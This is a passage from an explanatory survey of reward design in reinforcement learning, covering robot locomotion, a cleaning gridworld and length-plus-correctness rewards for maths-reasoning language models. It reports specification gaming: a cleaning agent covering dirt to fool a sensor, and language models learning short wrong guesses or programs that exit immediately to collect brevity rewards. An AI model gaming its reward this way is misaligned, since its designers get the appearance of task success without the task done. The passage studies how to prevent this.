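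Idling therefore earns about a quarter as much reward as success, yet the trained policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 trials. Training began with the spacecraft already within reach of motionless debris, so the policy could find the larger rewards early. Later rewards also depended on earlier steps, since the spacecraft received no reward for slowing the debris until it had a good grip.

The designers found two further weaknesses in the same project. The spacecraft could earn the reward for getting closer by grabbing the debris and pulling it in, so they disabled the arms when the spacecraft was far from the debris. Using one scale per constraint can also leave a limit with almost no effect. A speed limit of 0.01 m/s suits the capture, but the approach exceeds it by about 0.09 m/s, and that larger violation sets the scale. A dangerous drift during capture, 0.01 m/s over the limit, then gives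 a δ of only 0.25 × 0.01/0.09, or about 0.03. When the designers added a separate tight limit that applied only during contact and raised p to 0.5, the same drift gave a δ of about 0.5.

*SoloParkour* (2024), which uses CaT for a robot that crosses obstacles using vision, reduces the influence of extreme violations by taking their square roots.

Enforcing constraints more strictly can worsen performance on the main task. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), a humanoid trained with CaT repeatedly exceeded its joint-speed limits, while one trained with a newer method, DeCap, stayed within them. But a stricter DeCap setting raised the error in walking speed from 0.30 to 0.35 m/s, and applying the termination probability too early made training collapse.

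CaT was also one of the algorithms that failed to get Tachyon 3 upright. A likely reason is that the most important constraints in that task applied at the last step, when the robot had no future reward left to lose.

### Rewarding only the end of the episode

A robot that earns reward for matching a commanded speed loses some of it whenever it slows down to prepare for a jump. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, instead gave the four-legged robot ANYmal a target position and six seconds to get there. The task reward was zero for the first five seconds. During the last second it was

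r_task = 1/(1 + d²)

where d is the distance to the target in metres. Penalties for torque, collisions, abrupt commands and similar faults applied throughout.

An idle robot still earns a reward of 0.5 if the target is 1 metre away, 0.1 at 3 metres and 0.04 at 5 metres. Target distances were spread uniformly between 1 and 5 metres, so idling earns about 15% of the maximum on average. Walking to a target 1 metre away adds only 0.5, so a robot that would lose more than that in penalties on the way earns more by staying still.

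Early in training, most attempts at the task probably incur more in penalties than they gain in reward. Rudin and colleagues therefore added a temporary reward for moving towards the target at any speed. They removed it once the task reward reached half its maximum, so it worked like a small reward curriculum.

The robot then learned to wait until the last moment and sprint. Rudin and colleagues traced this to discounting. If the robot sends 50 commands per second and γ is 0.99, walking steadily for five seconds at a penalty of 1 per step gives a total discounted penalty of about 92. Waiting for four seconds and then running for one gives a total of about 5.3 times the penalty per running step. The sprint therefore incurs a smaller total penalty even if the penalty per step is up to 17 times as high for running as for walking. Without discounting, the limit would be five times.

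The fix was a small penalty on every step in which the robot moved slower than 0.1 m/s while more than 0.5 metres from the target. Every target started at least 1 metre away, so an idle robot lost reward throughout the episode. A robot moving at 0.11 m/s would avoid the penalty but cover only about 0.7 metres in six seconds. This loophole doesn't seem to have caused trouble, perhaps because the task reward for arriving is so much larger.

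The length of the reward period also mattered. When it was too short, the robot learned to lean or jump towards the target at the last moment, which would have made a real robot crash. With a reward period of a full second, the robot had to arrive and stop in a stable position.

To test the effect of the timing, Rudin and colleagues compared this reward with one given at every step for being near the target, and with ordinary speed tracking. The table shows the hardest terrain that each policy crossed at least 95% of the time in simulation.

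| Terrain | Speed tracking | Position, every step | Position, last second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, step height | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.2 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

Giving the reward only in the last second worked best on all the terrains, likely because the robot no longer loses task reward while it slows down, climbs or takes a detour. The improvement doesn't come from making idleness less rewarding, since an idle robot gets the same share of the maximum reward under both position rewards. The real robot jumped a 0.6-metre gap and climbed a 0.55-metre box.

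The late reward made training less reliable. Returns were harder for the critic to predict, and changing only the random seed could make a run fail. Rudin and colleagues reduced this problem with larger batches and shorter episodes.

### Charging for known exploits

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small problem in which a cost exactly measures the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward. A cleaning robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four units of dirt and one bin. It can vacuum up one unit at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug.

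The proxy is a cheap sensor's count of the cells that don't look dirty. The true reward is the number of units of dirt that reach the bin. The cost is 1 each time the robot covers dirt, plus 1 if it is still carrying a unit when the episode ends.

Let "proxy" mean the increase in the sensor's count over the episode. Each unit of dirt must then meet one of four fates:

| What happens to the unit | Proxy | True | Cost |
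|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot is still carrying it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot never touches it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the proxy equals the true reward plus the cost. Adding up the rows for all four units gives

proxy = true + cost

If something keeps the cost at or below K, then true = proxy − cost, and so

true ≥ proxy − K

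Osei's proof leaves out the untouched dirt. Including it doesn't change the result, but it does show that a robot that does nothing satisfies the bound for any K, because its proxy score, true reward and cost are all zero. The bound guarantees that a high proxy score reflects real cleaning, but not that the robot will clean anything.

The incentive to clean has to come from the training reward, which is the increase in the proxy minus twice the cost, plus some potential-based guidance. Without the guidance, a delivery earns 1, covering dirt loses 1 and idling earns 0, so idling is better than cheating but worse than doing the job.

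Discounting weakens the penalty for carrying dirt at the end. At γ = 0.95, the value Osei used, a robot that picks up a unit and holds it for the remaining 35 steps gains 1 immediately and loses only about 0.33 after discounting. Delivering the unit would earn more, but holding it still earns more than staying idle. Holding could be another local optimum, because the robot has to find the bin before it discovers the larger reward.

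Osei trained one DQN agent without the cost and one with it:

| Result | Without the cost | With the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor count | 23 | 23 |
| Units delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Units covered | 2 | 0 |
| Total cost | 2 | 1 |

The sensor gave both agents the same score, although only one had delivered any dirt. The second agent covered nothing, so its cost of 1 must come from a unit it was still carrying. Osei nevertheless describes its final policy as free of abandoned dirt. The first agent's sensor count also looks wrong, because the grid starts with 20 clean cells and covering two units should give 22.

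The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the second agent had other advantages. It trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards those of the agent without the penalty. That suggests the penalty was not enough by itself. Both agents also trained on a single layout, and Osei never trained an agent with a hard limit K.

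Requiring a minimum proxy score would rule out idleness, which the bound alone allows. If the designer requires the sensor count to rise by 4 and the cost to be 0, then by the identity the robot must deliver all four units. An idle robot would fail the first requirement. This is the same idea as the success constraint for game characters, and it doesn't require measuring deliveries directly.

### What the designer has to know

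All of these designs reduce the need to guess weights, but the designer has to supply other information instead.

| Design | What the designer must know before training | What can happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Success as a constraint | How to detect success, a rate the agent can reach, and a limit for each rule | The agent breaks rules to reach an impossible success rate |
| Only constraints | A limit for every part of the task, including the result | A missing requirement for the result makes idling acceptable |
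| Reward at risk after a violation | Physical limits, and a task reward that pays little for idling | The robot stops at obstacles and keeps its reward |
| Reward at the end | The target and a reasonable time limit | The robot can't arrive in time, so it gains little by trying |
| Cost for exploits | Every way to raise the proxy without doing the job | The agent uses an exploit that costs nothing |

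Detecting success is fairly easy in a simulator, which has the exact position of every object. A policy trained there doesn't need the detector once it runs on a real robot. If training has to use real sensors, the detector may be no more reliable than the one in the cleaning grid, and the agent may learn to trigger it without completing the task.

Setting limits on style takes more judgement than setting limits based on the hardware. Chane-Sane and colleagues required the Solo-12 robot to keep its body level only on flat ground. When they applied this and the other style rules everywhere, the robot's average success rate on the obstacles was 34%, because it can't climb a high platform without tilting.

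A list of exploits is the hardest of these to complete in advance. If the cleaning robot found a way to block the sensor, the proxy would rise while the true reward and the cost stayed at zero. The identity would then be false, and a low cost would no longer show that the robot had cleaned anything. A designer can find some exploits by training an agent on the proxy alone and watching what it does, but a more capable agent may find others. A success detector is usually the better choice when the designer can measure success reliably, because it doesn't require the designer to predict how the agent might fail.

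## The same failure in language models trained on several rewards

Language models that solve maths problems often write thousands of words of working before they answer. Every extra token (a word or piece of a word) takes computing time, so developers often train a model on two rewards at once. Typically, the model receives 1 for a correct final answer and 1 for staying under a length limit. Some developers also reward correct formatting, such as placing the answer between particular tags.

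Here, correctness is the task term, and length and format are auxiliary terms. A correct response requires solving the problem, but a model can make any response short by stopping early. A short wrong guess therefore corresponds to the idle policy, except that the guess earns the full length reward, while the idle arm scored zero.

Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time when its response exceeds the length limit and 20% of the time when it stays within the limit. With a length reward of weight w, the long response gets an average reward of 0.6 and the short one gets 0.2 + w, so the short response scores higher whenever w is above 0.4. At w = 1, even a short response that is never correct scores higher than the long one.

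### From rewards to a training signal

Most recent work on this problem uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of responses to the same question and adds up each response's rewards. A response's advantage is its total reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

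Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the weight on the length reward. On a hard question, every response in the group may be wrong, so a short response earns w and a long one earns 0. Halving w also halves the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. Any positive weight therefore pushes the model equally hard towards short responses on these questions, which require the most reasoning.

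Differences in scale between rewards can also lead training to neglect one of them. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of their sum. With standard deviations of 5 and 1, the sum's is about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.98 and 0.20 and training mostly follows the first reward. The paper's method standardises each reward separately before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

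They tested this on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised a small Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model eventually stopped using Japanese characters and returned simplified English. With MO-GRPO, the model ended at 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. A weak measure of the main task probably contributed to the failure, since one of the English outputs still scored 0.57 for accuracy.

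### A length reward on competition maths

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, also standardises each reward within its group. It then adds the results and standardises the sum across the whole training batch, so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards.

Their first test shows that a model can learn the harder reward and fail to learn the easier one. A small model learned to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. It produced the right format 76% of the time when trained with GRPO and 81% with GDPO. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the model learned to call tools almost as accurately but never produced the right format. The much wider range of the correctness reward is a likely reason.

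For maths, they trained DeepSeek models for 500 steps with a limit of 4,000 tokens. On the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model, both methods brought the length reward close to its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered and kept improving under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

Lowering the length weight had little effect on how often responses were too long. Liu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on the AIME, a difficult American school competition. Cutting the weight from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the share of over-long responses from 2.1% to 2.3% under GRPO, and from 0.2% to 0.8% under GDPO. At a weight of 0.25, the share was 4.9% under GRPO and 3.9% under GDPO.

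The AIME results suggest a reason. Compared with the untrained model, GRPO with the length reward at full weight reduced the share of over-long responses by 83.5 percentage points and accuracy by 5.2 points. If the two rewards are simply added, this trade raises the total whenever the length reward's weight is above 5.2/83.5, or about 0.06, as every tested weight was. This estimate is rough because the models were trained on other problems, and because shortening responses reduces accuracy on some problems by more than the average.

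### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

A conditioned reward is an easy reward that the model receives only when it has also earned a harder one:

conditioned r_length = r_length if r_correct ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the threshold t is 1. A wrong answer then gets a reward of 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer gets 1, and a short correct answer gets 1 + w. The designer still adds the rewards, but the model can no longer gain reward by neglecting the task, much as when task success is a constraint.

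A group of two responses shows that conditioning and GDPO's normalisation solve different problems. The table gives the second response's advantage at w = 1, before GDPO's final step across the batch. The first response's advantage is the negative of this.

| First response | Second response | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, long | Correct, short | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
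| Wrong, long | Wrong, short | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, short | Correct, long | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In the top row, the total rewards are 0 and 2. Their average is 1 and their standard deviation is 1.41, so GRPO gives the second response an advantage of 0.71. It gives the same advantage to a short wrong answer, whose total is 1. GDPO standardises the two rewards separately and then adds them, so a response that meets both goals gets a stronger signal of 1.41. GDPO alone still encourages short wrong answers over long wrong ones and doesn't favour a long correct answer over a short wrong one, but conditioning fixes both problems.

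The results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with a length weight of 1, show the two effects separately:

| Training | Length reward | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | Average accuracy on five maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO | Any short response | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GDPO | Any short response | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% |
| GRPO | Correct responses only | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
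| GDPO | Correct responses only | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% |

On the AIME, GDPO's normalisation alone adds 2.9 points to GRPO's accuracy, conditioning alone adds 3.1, and the two together add 7.5. Only the combination beats the untrained model. Across all five tests, conditioning adds 1.6 points to GDPO's average and nothing to GRPO's.

A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and the smaller differences could easily be noise. The change in length is much clearer. With conditioning, the model went over the limit more often on hard problems, though still far less often than before training.

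The weight also became a more useful control. With the conditioned reward, lowering it from 1.0 to 0.25 raised the over-long share from 29.2% to 51.2% under GRPO and from 12.3% to 32.8% under GDPO.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested, in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, whether wrong answers should earn a length reward. They trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model both ways. When only correct responses could earn the reward, the model averaged 63.3% on five maths tests and used 2,710 tokens per response. When all responses could earn it, the model averaged 60.2% and used 4,658 tokens, only slightly fewer than the 4,765 it used before this training.

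Strangely, rewarding every short response barely shortened the responses. Han and colleagues explain that a short wrong answer and a long correct one earned similar total rewards, which weakened the pressure to shorten correct answers. This explains the weaker pressure, but one would also expect more short guesses. Their sampling method may also matter, since it cut off nine of every twelve responses early and made the model answer immediately. The experiment supports conditioning, but it is not an example of a model neglecting the task for brevity.

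### Correct but too hasty

Conditioning makes blind guessing unprofitable, but it can still reward some loss of accuracy. If the model is right with probability p_long when it takes its time and p_short when it hurries, hurrying pays when

p_short × (1 + w) > p_long

At w = 1, a model that is right 60% of the time with long responses gets a higher expected reward from short ones if they are right more than 30% of the time. At w = 0.25, the short responses would have to be right more than 48% of the time.

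In *Think Right*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured a loss of this kind. They first trained the model Qwen3-4B on correctness, then tried adding a length reward for correct responses only. Average response length across four tests fell from 6,100 to 2,800 tokens. Accuracy fell mostly on the hard problems. It dropped from 44.4% to 37.8% on AIME but stayed at 77.4% on the AMC, an easier competition.

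Their full method therefore adjusts to each problem's difficulty, which it estimates from how often the model answers correctly. It compares a response's length only with the lengths of responses to problems of similar difficulty, and removes more of the reasoning on easy problems. With this method, the model reached 45.5% accuracy on AIME and used an average of 4,800 tokens across the four tests.

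Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025), in *Learning When to Stop*, found the same trade-off in small models that reason in internal numerical states instead of words. They penalized length only in correct responses and centred the penalty on zero so that shortening every response couldn't raise a group's total reward. The penalty could still lead a model to give up accuracy for brevity, because GRPO compares responses within a group and the shorter correct ones still had the higher advantage.

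A second term rewarded longer reasoning on questions where some of the model's responses were wrong. With both terms, one model used 53% fewer reasoning tokens, and its accuracy went from 49.7% to 50.1%. Another used 62% fewer, and its accuracy fell from 51.4% to 48.1%.

The penalty's coefficient in these runs was only 0.0001, but the penalty could still have a large effect. It applied only when every response in a group was correct, so the rewards in that group differed only because of response length. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then largely cancels the coefficient, just as it cancels w when every response is wrong.

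### Turning down a reward that is nearly earned

Standardising each reward separately heavily penalises rare failures on a reward the model has almost mastered. Suppose 15 of 16 responses are short, half of the 16 are correct, and the one long response is correct. Its correctness advantage is +1. Its length advantage is −3.87, because the standard deviation is small when nearly all the responses are short. The total is −2.87, so training discourages a correct answer because it is the only long one.

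Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce a reward's weight as it approaches its maximum:

adjusted weight = w × (1 − s)^γ

Here s is the batch's average reward as a fraction of the possible range, and γ (not the discount factor) sets how strongly the weight responds to s. At γ = 0 the method is the same as GDPO. If the whole batch resembles the group above and γ is 0.75, the length weight falls to 0.125 and the correctness weight to 0.59. The long correct response then has an advantage of about +0.11, so training makes it slightly more likely.

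They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a tighter length reward, which fell from 1 at 1,024 tokens to 0 at 2,048. The table gives averages over four maths tests.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

The new method recovered the accuracy that GDPO lost, but its responses were 76% longer. The setting γ partly controls how much brevity the designer gives up. On a separate set of problems, raising γ from 0.25 to 1 increased correctness from 47.6% to 54.0% and lowered the average length reward from 0.99 to 0.90.

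The average also obscures a large drop on the AIME, from 50.0% before training to 28.3% with the new method and 22.2% with GDPO. The score before training is puzzling, because the test cut off every response at 4,096 tokens, and Liu and colleagues found that 85.6% of AIME responses from what appears to be the same model ran past 4,000. The comparison between the two trained models is therefore more reliable than the comparison with the score before training.

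A reward that the model cannot fully earn causes a different problem. Its average stays low, so it keeps most of its weight even when the model can make little further progress. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the distance between a reward's average and its maximum can be larger than the improvement the model can actually make.

### What a competent start changes

The untrained arm almost never moved its cube to the target, so it had few successes to learn from. These language models already solve many of their problems before this training begins, so a large share of their responses earns the correctness reward from the first step. A short response can also still be right. With a limit of several thousand tokens, the models therefore usually lose a few points of accuracy, and sometimes none.

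Much tighter limits can make a model neglect the main task almost entirely. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) added a reward for responses under 200 tokens to the reward for correctness. A small Qwen model trained only on correctness took 205 tokens to correctly find the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. After training on the sum of the two rewards, it gave a wrong answer in 8 tokens. A larger model, Qwen3-4B, scored 0.220 for solving a problem within four attempts when trained on the plain sum. It scored 0.581 when brevity was rewarded only for correct answers, and its responses were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

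Li and colleagues also analysed a simplified setting with two kinds of response. Suppose a guess is always short and is correct 10% of the time, while a careful response is correct 91% of the time and is both correct and short 10% of the time. With equal weights, the average reward is 1.1 for the guess and 1.01 for the careful response. They prove that an idealised version of GRPO, without random sampling error, eventually trains the model to always guess, even if it starts out giving careful responses far more often. If only correct responses can receive the length reward, the average for the guess falls to 0.2, while the average for the careful response stays at 1.01.

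In their experiments, lowering the length weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. Standardising each reward separately did not prevent the collapse either. When they rewarded programs for running fast, models wrote programs that exited immediately and solved nothing, a failure similar to that of an arm that never moves.

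Conditioning requires the designer to know which reward matters most. Li and colleagues choose that reward automatically by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes the model least. This method picked correctness in every setting they tested, but it could pick the wrong reward if the main task requires a large change in behaviour.

A reward curriculum could also give only limited help against this collapse. A robot's curriculum teaches the task before adding penalties, and these language models had in effect already been through that first stage. They still stopped doing the task, because a short guess received a higher combined reward. Adding the length reward later would leave that incentive in place, so the designer has to change the reward or loosen the limit.
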